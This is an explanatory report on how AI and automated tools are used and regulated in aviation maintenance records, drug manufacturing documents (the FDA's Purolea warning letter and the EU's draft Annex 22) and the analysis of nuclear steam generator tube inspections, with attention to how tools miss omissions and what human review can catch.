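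*Optimizing Aerospace Data With AI*, a marketing paper from the software company ePlaneAI, reports that in a test on a million part numbers, nearly 5% had a certificate date in the future. Such errors are easy to detect by comparing the date with the current one. The paper doesn't report how many bad entries the company missed. It also reports up to 11 spellings of a single part number across different systems. A tool that searches for only one spelling could report a document as missing when it is filed under another.

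The closest measurements come from outside aviation. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify text removed from a document. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models that had the original and edited versions side by side scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding insertions, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. For omissions, the score fell by 56.9% on average. Documents with fewer omissions were harder, which is a discouraging result for finding one missing record in a large file. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the models could compare the edited document with the original, whereas nobody could give Boeing's inspector a complete version of the file.

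Models did much better in *AbsenceBench* when a placeholder marked the missing text. An empty field is such a placeholder, but a record that nobody created leaves no mark. People may have less trouble with omissions than models do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing clinical notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. It is an open question whether the same is true of engineers reviewing maintenance files.

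### What a clean result means

When a tool reports that a document is missing, a person can check by looking for that document. Checking a report that nothing is missing would mean going through the whole file again, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. So people are likely to catch the tool's false alarms but not the missing documents it fails to report.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the tool misses many gaps. Take an invented example of 1,000 aircraft files, 50 of which lack a required record. The tool flags 60% of the incomplete files and wrongly flags 2% of the complete ones:

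| | Record missing | File complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a gap | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| Tool reports no gaps | 20 | 931 | 951 |

Before the search, any given file had a 5% chance of being incomplete. That chance rises to 30/49, or about 61%, if the tool reports a gap, and falls only to 20/951, or about 2%, if it reports none. A reported gap multiplies the odds of a missing record by 0.60/0.02 = 30, while a clean result divides them by 0.98/0.40, or about 2.5.

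A better tool could reverse the comparison. If it caught 99% of the incomplete files, a clean result would divide the odds that a file was incomplete by 98, which would be very good evidence. But nobody can claim that rate for a tool without measuring how much it misses, and a tool that catches most missing certificates may still catch no unrecorded work. A clean result does not change the odds of a gap that the tool cannot detect, and an empty-field check at Renton would have produced such a result.

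A developer could estimate the miss rate by removing some records from files known to be complete and counting how many of the gaps the tool fails to flag. This test may be too easy, because other documents often still refer to a deleted record but may never mention one that nobody created.

A tool should therefore report the scope of its search along with the result. The user needs to know which systems it searched and up to what time, which records it expected and why, which pages it could not read, and which sources it left out. For the door plug, an honest report from an empty-field check might have read like this (the wording is invented):

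> The search found no blank fields in the build record for this aircraft as of 09:00 on 20 September 2023. It did not cover the Shipside Action Tracker, messages or photographs, and it did not check whether the rivet repair required anyone to open or remove a part. It cannot detect work that nobody recorded.

From the longer summary, the inspector would have learned that the rivet repair might have disturbed something else, and how to check: ask the door team, or have someone remove a wall panel and look. A summary of the same search that read "No gaps found" would have been shorter but omitted both points.

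## Europe's proposed aviation rules: levels of AI assistance

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is drafting rules on how much an AI system may do by itself and what information it must give its users. The draft rules sort AI systems into levels by how much of a decision they take over from a person. Most tools that help an engineer or mechanic prepare to sign off on work would probably be in the lower levels, if the rules cover them at all.

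### Two drafts and no final text

In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI and guidance on how to meet them. EASA wrote it in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, whose Article 108 concerns aviation.

The other document is the agency's AI Concept Paper, which sets out ideas for later rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking, bases the work on Issue 2 of that paper (2024). A draft of Issue 3 followed on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the paper to advanced automation and more techniques, including symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and logic.

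Neither draft is binding. But EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) explains that the agency had already applied earlier concept papers to some certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product.

The consultation on the November proposal ended on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's list of consultations. Comments on the draft of Issue 3 were due by 12 August. A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each aviation domain. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would come in 2026. In September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent AI publications in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The list includes neither the second proposal nor a response to comments on the first, and the paper gives no date for either.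 A maintenance company that wants to comply therefore has only drafts to work from.

### The levels

EASA's conference paper describes four levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft of Issue 3, summarises the sub-levels in the blogger's words, which may differ from EASA's exact definitions.

| Level | EASA's description | Sub-levels in the blog post's summary |
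|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making | None given |
| 1: augmentation and assistance | AI supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decision-making | 1A sharpens what the person perceives; 1B helps the person choose a decision or action |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | AI makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight | 2A helps the person reach their own goal; 2B pursues a goal that it shares with the person |
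| 3: advanced automation | AI may perform operations with limited or no real-time human intervention | In 3A a person watches from a distance and can step in when alerted; in 3B no person is involved |

A tool moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it starts to carry out decisions. At 1B it may recommend a single answer with great confidence, but nothing happens until a person acts on it. At 2A it can select and perform an action, though the person can still override it.

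Level 2B is also called "teaming". The blog post describes a 2B system as one that shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with the person, and communicates with them. A chatbot that discusses a defect fluently would still be at Level 1 if the engineer makes every decision.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, describes Level 3 differently in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, saying that people can override the system at 3A but not at 3B. He also says that EASA does not expect any Level 2 or 3A system to be approved before 2035, so for now the distinctions within Level 1 matter most to engineers.

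The levels measure a tool's authority, which can differ greatly from its influence. If an engineer accepts every recommendation from a 1B tool, the tool in effect makes the decisions, but it is still classified as 1B. EASA partly makes up for this with a second scale, the assurance level, which reflects how much damage a system's failure could cause. Systems whose failure could cause more damage get deeper scrutiny.

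### What the people who sign must already do

European law already regulates the people who would use these tools. Under Part 145, the rules for maintenance organisations, only authorised certifying staff may issue a certificate of release to service on the organisation's behalf. They may do so only after it has been verified that the organisation has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered, and only if there is no known non-compliance that would endanger flight safety. The organisation must define the scope of each person's authorisation, provide recurrent training, and ensure that certifying staff have at least six months of relevant maintenance experience in any two-year period. It must also have a method for catching errors after a critical task, such as an inspection by a second person.

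Because of the word "known", a defect that nobody has found does not prevent a release. If a search tool fails to retrieve the record of a defect, the certifying staff may sign in good faith, unaware of the defect.

Part 21, the rules for aircraft design and production, has a similar safeguard. Before a design organisation declares to EASA that a design meets the requirements, someone must independently verify the evidence. Under EASA's guidance, this person, often called a compliance verification engineer, should not have created the evidence and should sign the compliance documents, but may work alongside the people who prepare those documents.

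An AI tool could weaken this independence without breaking the rule. Suppose an engineer uses a tool to draft a report on the strength of a wing fitting, and the checker uses the same tool to summarise the report and find the supporting tests. The checker did not create the evidence, but if the tool overlooks a failed test, both people may miss it. The checker could avoid this by searching the test archive directly.

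EASA is also revising the maintenance regulation for other reasons. Its *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-12 (B)* (2025) includes changes to provisions on certifying staff and release certificates. The consultation closed on 30 April 2026.

### Applying the levels to three tools

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, an EASA representative, lists support for visual inspection and for troubleshooting as its examples for aircraft maintenance. The three tools below are invented, and their levels are based on an interpretation of the descriptions above.

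A certifying technician might ask an AI tool for the maintenance records on a landing gear and get back work orders, certificates and open defects. The tool is probably Level 1A, because she uses it directly and it helps her gather information. It could be Level 0 only if nobody used it directly and its output had no link to a decision, but she needs the records to decide on a release. If the tool also marked the records complete and closed the task automatically, it would be making a decision, and Level 2 would fit better.

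A mechanic enters a low oil pressure reading into a tool that ranks likely defects, and it lists a faulty sensor first, a leak second and a worn pump third. The tool helps him choose what to inspect, so it is probably 1B. Software that only highlights marks in a photograph would be closer to 1A. The classification is harder if the tool hides every cause it ranks as unlikely. The mechanic still chooses what to inspect, but the tool has removed some of the options, and the short descriptions of the levels do not make clear whether that counts as an automatic decision.

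A tool that proposes release of an aircraft compares the completed tasks with the work order and recommends that the technician sign the release certificate. This is also Level 1B as long as she makes the decision. If the tool issued the certificate and gave her ten minutes to cancel it, it would be at Level 2, but Part 145 allows only certifying staff to issue the certificate.

The defect-ranking tool and the release tool therefore have the same sub-level, although their mistakes have very different consequences. The mechanic may lose an hour if he checks the sensor first and the pump is at fault, but people could die if the technician releases an aircraft with an unfinished repair. EASA's scheme can treat the two tools differently only through their assurance levels, so an organisation that looked only at the AI level would miss the most important difference between them.

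### Whether office tools are covered

It is unclear whether the scheme covers ordinary office software, such as a program that searches old concessions or drafts a compliance report. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) presents a framework of this kind for certification documents.

There are good reasons to expect the proposed rules to cover some AI tools used in engineering review. The terms of reference list design, production and maintenance organisations among those affected, and EASA intends to amend the regulations that contain Part 21 and Part 145. But Waller's slides show "AI-based tools" as a separate strand of work from the rulemaking on AI trustworthiness. The conference paper also distinguishes AI-based systems that support operations or human decisions from AI-based tools that find patterns in large data sets or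 prioritise safety information. A program that ranks old concessions for an engineer could fall into either category.

EASA's thinking is clearest in that paper's paragraph on tools used by approved organisations. EASA suggests that the rules for each domain should include a risk-based filter to decide whether a tool needs qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose. A tool might not need qualification if people "fully and independently" verify its output. If staff skip that check and use the output for work that affects safety, EASA thinks the tool should need qualification, and the higher the risk, the more demanding the qualification.

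This principle is sensible because it is based on what people do with the output. It also limits how much time an unqualified tool can save, since full verification would include repeating the tool's search.

A spot check is much weaker than full verification. Take an invented file in which a tool has marked 400 required documents as correct, although two of them belong to another aircraft. A technician picks 40 at random and reads them carefully. The chance that she sees neither of the wrong ones is

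(360 × 359) / (400 × 399) ≈ 0.81,

so she has only about a 19% chance of finding a mistake. She would have verified 10% of the documents but could easily come away believing that the tool works perfectly.

EASA's paper does not specify whether a spot check is ever enough, whether the same person may use the tool and verify its output, or who decides that a tool passes the filter. The second proposal is the natural place to settle these points, since it is meant to adapt the framework to individual domains. Until then, a cautious organisation could assume that a tool needs evidence of its accuracy whenever nobody repeats its work.

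### Oversight, explanation, training and records

For systems within the scheme, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The person needs a clear and workable role, with training, alerts and the ability to override the system and recover from its mistakes. The ability to override is of little use unless the engineer has time to judge when it is needed. The agency suggests that authorities ask whether this role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

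The explanation required depends on who needs it. The blog post on Issue 3 distinguishes operational explainability, which gives the user the right information at the right moment, from development explainability, the deeper technical account that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. For the records tool, a useful operational explanation would include where each document came from and which archives the search left out, so that the technician could decide whether to look elsewhere. A description of the neural network would not help with that decision.

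Developers would also have to define the operational domain, the conditions the system can handle. A records tool might work well on typed English work orders but fail on handwritten ones. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems may invent an answer at the limits of their domain without warning the user. Defining the domain therefore helps the technician only if the tool can also detect a handwritten page and refer it to a person.

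Training should cover the system's limits as well as how to operate it. Waller's slides list the loss of human skills among the risks to assess, and move over-reliance from the guidance on ethics to the guidance on human factors. The AI Act has its own training provision, Article 4, which Mitchell told Halldale requires staff to have sufficient "AI literacy". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, softens this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. The EU reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every company and added to the compliance burden.

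Once a system is in use, the organisation would have to monitor its performance. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. For the records tool, one indicator could be how many deliberately removed documents it identifies as missing in a monthly test. The number of searches per day would be easier to measure but would not show what the tool misses.

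EASA also proposes to forbid systems from learning while in certified use. Developers would train a new version separately and introduce it through a documented change. This would make it possible to establish which version of the model an engineer used. However, the rule may not cover additions to the archive the tool searches, which can also change its results.

### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

Article 6(3) might seem to exempt many of these tools from the strictest rules in the AI Act. In the text the EU adopted in 2024, it applies to systems that would otherwise be high-risk because their use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Such a system escapes that status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

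- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of an activity that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that is relevant to one of the uses in Annex III.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

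This exemption has no bearing on collecting maintenance records, even though that looks like a preparatory task, because Annex III does not include aircraft design or maintenance. It includes uses in recruitment, education, credit scoring and border control. A tool that assigned jobs to mechanics based on their individual behaviour could be on the list, because the Act treats that as an employment use. The condition about patterns concerns only patterns in people's decisions, so it might fit software that compares an engineer's concessions with her earlier ones, but not software that looks for cracks.

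AI in aviation products comes under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, which covers safety components of products that are subject to certain other EU laws and need an outside assessment. But most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in aviation products. Instead, Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, which is why EASA is drafting its own scheme.

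The July 2026 regulation also narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, which explain the purpose of the changes, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The recitals exclude systems whose only purpose is to assist users, improve efficiency or automate work. Whether a records tool falls into the category could therefore depend on whether its vendor sells it to stop unsafe aircraft from flying or only to save time. EASA published its November proposal eight months before the regulation, so it is not yet clear how the agency will deal with this change.

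EASA's idea of a filter based on verification suits engineering reviews better than a test based on the type of task or the vendor's stated purpose. Gathering documents is preparatory work, but leaving out one refusal can change the decision on a defective part.

### Objections about cost

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports concerns that compliance costs could slow development and affect companies' competitive position. Experts warned that adapting could require significant investment, especially for companies with limited resources. The article doesn't estimate these costs, and EASA planned only a "light" impact assessment in its terms of reference.

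EASA replied that the consultation would help it balance strict assurance with the flexibility that innovation needs. It also told Halldale that low-risk applications could advance faster under the framework, while the most critical ones would face stronger oversight. Large companies had an early chance to influence the draft because the rulemaking group included Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

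The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, worries that AI will be regulated too little. It wants AI systems to meet the same standards as any other aviation system, and opposes giving them even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. EASA could largely satisfy the association on Level 1 tools, since people still make the decisions, but Level 2 includes the limited authority that the association opposes.

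For a small maintenance company, the cost will depend largely on who has to qualify a tool, which EASA's conference paper leaves open. Suppose, with invented figures, that qualification costs €100,000 and fifty companies buy the same records tool. If each company has to qualify it, they will spend €5 million in total. If the vendor can qualify it once and each company spends €5,000 testing it on its own records, the total is €350,000. The companies would still need to run their own tests, because a tool that works well on one airline's typed records may miss half of another's handwritten ones.

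## A drug maker's unreviewed AI documents: the Purolea warning letter

Europe's aviation regulator is still drafting rules on AI, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already applied long-standing quality rules to a company that relied on it. In April 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which makes homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. A warning letter is a formal notice of violations that the company must answer in writing. If the company does not correct the problems, FDA may seize its products or seek a court order. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations.

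FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), follows a three-day inspection in October 2025. The owner told investigators that she had used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA's requirements. A specification sets the limits that an ingredient or product must meet, and a master production record is the template that staff follow for every batch. The company's quality unit had not reviewed the AI-generated documents.

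The investigators also found that the company had distributed its drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification requires. For a cream, this could include samples from the top, middle and bottom of several full-size batches, to show that the mixer spreads the ingredients evenly. The owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told her.

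### Which failures involved AI

Most of the findings had no reported connection with AI:

| Finding | Law or rule | What FDA reports about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insects, filth and leaves in the building; a loading door that exposed manufacturing to the outdoors | Federal drug law, on insanitary conditions | Nothing |
| No microbiological tests on finished batches | 21 CFR 211.165(b) | Nothing |
| Inadequate tests on ingredients; unverified reliance on suppliers' certificates | 21 CFR 211.84 | Nothing |
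| No assurance that anyone reviewed batch records before release | 21 CFR 211.22(a) | Nothing |
| Unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes | Federal drug law, on new drugs | Nothing |
| No review of specifications, procedures and production records | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | AI agents created the documents |
| No process validation before distribution | 21 CFR 211.100 | The owner said the agent had never told her about it |

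Quality Digest argues that the AI problems in the letter stemmed from the ordinary ones, which is mostly right. Software did not cause the leaves on the floor, and a company that copied its procedures from a website without checking them would have broken the same rule.

The missing tests are harder to classify, because a company normally writes such tests into its specifications and procedures, and Purolea had used AI to create its own. FDA does not report whether the AI left the tests out or the staff ignored tests it had included.

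FDA also does not describe any errors in the AI-written documents. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), called them "completely inaccurate", but nothing in the published letter confirms this. She guessed that the company had used an ordinary commercial tool. The letter does not include the owner's instructions to the tool. If the owner asked only for a mixing procedure, the tool could have written a correct one without mentioning validation, which is not a step in mixing. The case therefore provides very little evidence about how well AI drafts drug documents, though it establishes a good deal about a company's duties.

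### The two rules and FDA's condition

Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), the quality unit must approve or reject any procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Section 211.100 covers procedures for production and process control. As Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) explains, the company must design these procedures to assure the same four properties. The departments concerned must draft, review and approve them, and the quality unit must then review and approve them. Staff must follow them in production, and record and justify any deviation.

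FDA interprets section 211.100 as requiring process validation, although the section does not contain those words. The section requires procedures that assure quality, and a company that has never tested its process has no basis for that assurance. A reviewer who knows the text but not FDA's interpretation could miss the requirement.

Both rules apply regardless of who or what wrote the first draft, so FDA could cite the company without a special rule on AI. Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation.

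### Why a review of each document would not have been enough

Suppose an AI tool writes ten documents for a skin cream. A careful reviewer checks them for a week, corrects two mixing temperatures and a wrong unit, and approves all ten. Every sentence is now accurate, but the company still has not validated its process. Rereading the documents would not help, because the mistake is the missing validation rather than anything written in them.

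As with the door plug at Boeing's factory, someone can notice a missing record only if they have a reason to expect it. Here that reason has to come from a list of the company's duties. If the rules impose 40 duties and the documents cover 39, the reviewer can find the missing one by comparing the documents with the list.

The list of duties has to come from somewhere other than the tool. If the tool left validation out of the documents, it may also leave it out of the list. The reviewer would compare 39 duties with the same 39 and conclude that the file was complete. Asking the tool is still worthwhile, and a direct question about what a company must do before selling a drug might well have produced the right answer. But an owner who has never heard of process validation cannot tell whether an answer that omits it is complete. The regulations, FDA's guidance and a qualified person are better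 starting points. The same would apply to a reactor licence application drafted by AI.

This exposes a limit in FDA's condition for resuming production, which covers the tool's output but not requirements the tool never mentioned. FDA could reply that a reviewer who checks for compliance must know the rules, and an experienced quality manager does know many of them from memory. But Richardson concluded that nobody at Purolea knew enough to see what was wrong. The consultant's audit would address that better, because the consultant would start from the regulations instead of the company's documents.

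In *What You're Not Told by AI*, Hubmayr attributes the failure to automation bias and warns that a professional-looking procedure can omit process validation without any sign that something is missing. The warning is sound, but the evidence does not establish automation bias as the cause. Although polished text may well make reviewers less careful, nobody at Purolea reviewed the documents. The owner may have trusted the tool because she lacked the knowledge to check its output.

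An article in Pharmaceutical Technology recommends that companies assemble approved source documents before asking AI to draft anything, and that an expert then check the draft against them. (One of the article's two authors runs GxPilot, a vendor.) This check would catch a wrong temperature, but it would catch a missing validation report only if someone had a list that included one. A new company may also have few approved documents to assemble.

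### Europe's draft Annex 22

The European Union is considering stricter limits in a new annex to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standards for making medicines. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex in cooperation with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates.

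PIC/S's *Annex 22*, dated July 2025, covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only machine-learning models that are static (they do not keep learning while in use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). A camera system that accepts or rejects tablets could qualify. The manufacturer would have to test it on data not used to develop it and show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces.

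Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other uses, qualified staff must make sure that the output is suitable. It is unclear whether Purolea's documents would count as critical. A specification directly affects product quality, which suggests that they would, but a manufacturer could argue that a draft affects nothing until the quality unit approves it. On the stricter reading, European companies could not use AI to draft such documents, although FDA permits it with review.

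Lack of determinism is a weak reason for the exclusion, because a deterministic model could still leave out process validation every time. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, gives better reasons, although he doubts that a ban is the answer. A manufacturer usually cannot inspect a language model's training data, so it cannot prove that its test cases were not in that data. The vendor may change the model without the manufacturer noticing. A model can also assign a high probability to a false statement, so its confidence is a poor guide to when a person should step in.

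The draft also covers permitted models that only advise a person and that the manufacturer has therefore tested less thoroughly. The manufacturer must then describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and the consistency of their performance, and keep records of the process. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, the person may have to review or test every output. Drapeau summarises this by saying that the less assurance a company has about the model, the more it needs about the reviewer. FDA's letter requires an authorised reviewer but doesn't mention measuring that reviewer's performance.

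None of this is in force, and the exclusion of generative AI may not survive. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about safeguards that might make generative AI acceptable. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions for the experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) shows that industry associations supplied the speakers who led each topic, so the agency may have heard more about how to permit these tools than about where to prohibit them.

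Drapeau found no final text as of 11 August and reported that the inspectors planned to send one to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. A later article, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), still calls the annex a draft.

### Can anyone review everything?

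FDA's condition applied to one company that had reviewed none of its AI documents, but the agency has since stated it more generally. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, as saying an expert from the quality unit must clear any AI output before anyone acts on it. The article asks how much review this requires, since reviewing everything could use up the time the tool saves.

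Take an invented factory whose AI tools produce 600 outputs a month. Twenty are specifications, procedures or master production records, which take three hours each to review. The other 580 are meeting notes, training outlines and search summaries, at 20 minutes each. The total is

20 × 3 + 580 × 1/3 ≈ 253 hours,

which is more than one full-time reviewer can do. About three quarters of that time would go to the 580 lesser documents.

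The quality unit would have to spend the first 60 hours whatever FDA's position on AI, because it would have to approve those twenty documents whoever wrote them. The objection is much stronger for the other 580. National Law Review describes a possible standard under which a tool proven reliable would need less review. Pharmaceutical Technology also favours review proportionate to risk, and cites ICH Q9(R1), an international guideline that matches effort to risk but does not excuse anyone from a legal requirement. Until FDA clarifies what it will accept, quality staff have good reason to be cautious about reviewing less, because the agency may hold them responsible for what they miss.

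Review in proportion to risk is the more workable approach, provided that the company judges the risk by the decision that depends on the output. Even a routine summary of customer complaints could lead to harm if it leaves out two reports of mould and the quality unit relies on it when deciding whether to release the next batch. Such a summary needs a check against the original complaints, while a training outline might need only a quick read. A company also shouldn't measure a tool's reliability only by the mistakes that reviewers corrected, because a tool that often leaves things out could score very well if reviewers don't notice the omissions.

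The check for missing duties should not be reduced according to risk in this way. It doesn't need to be, because the number of duties does not grow with the number of AI outputs. A factory with 600 outputs a month has the same list as one with 20. If the list has 40 duties and each takes 15 minutes to check, the check takes ten hours per product and needs repeating only when the rules, the product or the process changes.

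Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers can spot an invented reference, an unsupported causal claim, a fact the model has altered, and a model that has gone beyond its intended use. A reviewer could pass all four tests by closely reading what is on the page. To test whether reviewers also notice omissions, companies could remove the validation report from a complete file and see whether the reviewer asks for it.

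## Steam generator tubes: software as one of two independent analysts

Nuclear plants have long used software to review inspection data, whereas at Purolea software wrote documents that nobody reviewed. The plants' software analyses data from thousands of thin metal tubes and reports signals that look like flaws. Two analysts examine the same data separately so that one might catch what the other misses, and software can now replace either or both.

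In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through the steam generator's tubes and boils separate water outside them, making the steam that drives the turbine. The tube walls are the thinnest part of the boundary around the reactor's radioactive water, so a cracked tube can let that water leak into the steam system. Tubes can crack, corrode, or wear where they touch their supports. Plants inspect them during shutdowns, partly to judge whether they will hold until the next inspection.

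### What the probe measures

An inspector pulls a probe containing a wire coil through the tube. Alternating current in the coil induces circular currents, called eddy currents, in the tube wall. A crack disrupts these currents, which slightly changes the coil's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009), a report on a test of human analysts for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), puts this change at about one part in a million. Modern instruments detect it easily, but cracks are hard to identify because dents, deposits and the steel plates that support the tubes also change the impedance.

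Analysts therefore look at the shape of the signal as well as its size. The size, measured in volts, shows how strongly something disturbed the currents. The phase, an angle that describes the signal's timing, helps them judge how deep a flaw is and whether it started on the inside or the outside of the tube. They also combine measurements at several frequencies to cancel most of the signal from a support plate.

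Plants usually inspect a whole tube with a probe called a bobbin coil. In the NRC test it moved at about 53 cm per second and took about 15 readings per centimetre, so a 20-metre tube would produce about 30,000 readings on each channel. Rotating probes give more detail, and plants use them to check suspicious places.

### Two separate readings

The NRC test organised the analysis the way the industry does. In each team, a primary analyst and a secondary analyst went through the same data and reported independently. Two resolution analysts settled any disagreements between them and reviewed any flaw that both had reported. If the resolution analysts could not agree, an independent analyst from a power company made the final decision.

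If the primary and secondary analysts both reported no detectable degradation in a section of tube, that section was not analyzed further. The only exception was a sample of 40 sections that the independent analyst reviewed to see whether the team was missing flaws. The replica steam generator in the test had 3,600 sections, so this sample could easily have missed a few overlooked flaws.

Inspectors describe an analyst's performance with two numbers. The probability of detection is the share of real flaws of a given kind and size that the analyst reports. The false call rate is the share of sound sections where the analyst reports a flaw. An analyst can raise the probability of detection by reporting weaker signals, but this usually raises the false call rate too.

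### Software in one role, then in both

Software for analysing tube data dates from the early 1980s. By 2012, plants had used it to replace the secondary analyst, the primary analyst, or both, according to NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, which Argonne National Laboratory wrote that year and NRC published in 2016.

Which of the two roles the software takes matters little, because a person in the other role still examines all the data. Using software in both roles is a larger change, because if the programs report nothing in a tube, there may be nobody who looks at its signals.

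The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry research body, publishes guidelines for these inspections. Under the seventh revision, which was current when Argonne wrote its study, two programs that replaced both analysts had to use independent algorithms. Programs from different vendors did not qualify if they detected flaws in similar ways. The guidelines also recommended that at least one human team review how the programs had characterised the signals. The team would catch a program that mistook a dent for a crack, but it would not review a flaw that neither program had reported.

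To qualify, a program had to show a probability of detection of at least 80%, with 90% confidence, for each category of flaw in a test database. A test with as few as 11 flaws can meet this requirement if the program finds them all, because a program that detects exactly 80% of flaws would do so only about 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). False calls did not count towards this general qualification. The program then had to pass a further test on signals relevant to the particular plant.

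### The Argonne study

Argonne's replica has 400 tubes, each made of nine short sections. Five sections represent the free span, where nothing touches the tube, three represent the places where the tube passes through support plates, and the lowest represents the thick plate that holds the tube ends. The researchers put in hundreds of flaws, mostly cracks grown in the laboratory, and added dents and artificial deposits. About half the flaws went more than 80% of the way through the tube wall.

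A qualified team collected the probe data in 1999, and eleven teams of human analysts later analyzed it. NRC reports a probability of detection of about 85% in the free span and 70% at the support plates for cracks on the outside of the tube that went 60% of the way through the wall. The probability was above 95% in both places for cracks severe enough to fail or leak at three times the normal pressure difference.

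For the software study, Argonne ran the same bobbin coil data through Computer Data Screening, a widely used program from the American company Zetec. The program first locates the support plates and other landmarks. It then looks for signals above a set voltage and reports those whose size, phase and apparent depth satisfy its rules for a flaw. The researchers tuned the rules on a subset of tubes and applied them to the whole replica, once with a single set of rules for each region and once with several overlapping sets.

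| Region and settings | Flaws missed | False calls |
|---|---|---|
| Support plates, one set of rules | 23 | 49 |
| Support plates, several sets | 12 | 93 |
| Free span, one set of rules | A few more than with two sets | 81 |
| Free span, two sets | No count published | 175 |

At the support plates, the extra rules found 11 more flaws and produced 44 more false calls, or four for each additional flaw. That seems worthwhile if a rotating probe can quickly rule out the false calls. NRC does not state how many flaws it graded there, but the replica had 100 stress corrosion cracks and a few other flaws at the support plates before the researchers excluded some from grading. These figures suggest a miss rate of very roughly 10% with the extra rules (12 missed) and 20% without them (23 missed).

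The study plots the probability of detection against flaw depth for the software and the human teams. At the support plates, the software did better than the teams' combined result with several sets of rules and worse with one, but the differences were small compared with the spread between teams. In the free span, the software did better than the teams with either setting. NRC concludes that software can match or exceed human detection if the plant tolerates more false calls.

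The program made many more false calls in the free span than the human teams did. The teams had a false call rate of 0.1% there, and about 1,900 of the 2,000 free-span sections had no flaw, so a typical team would have made about two false calls, against 81 or 175 for the program. The comparison is rough, because the researchers sometimes counted several software calls on one spot separately. Some of the program's false calls also came from magnetic markers at the ends of the tube sections, which the human analysts had read about in their training manual. But even if half of the 81 calls were duplicates or markers, the program would still have made about twenty times as many false calls as a typical team.

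Human analysts also made many false calls when the signals were ambiguous. At dented support plates, their false call rate with the bobbin coil was 44%. The over-reporting was deliberate, because a dent can hide a crack and analysts learn to report any doubtful signal so that it can be checked with the rotating probe.

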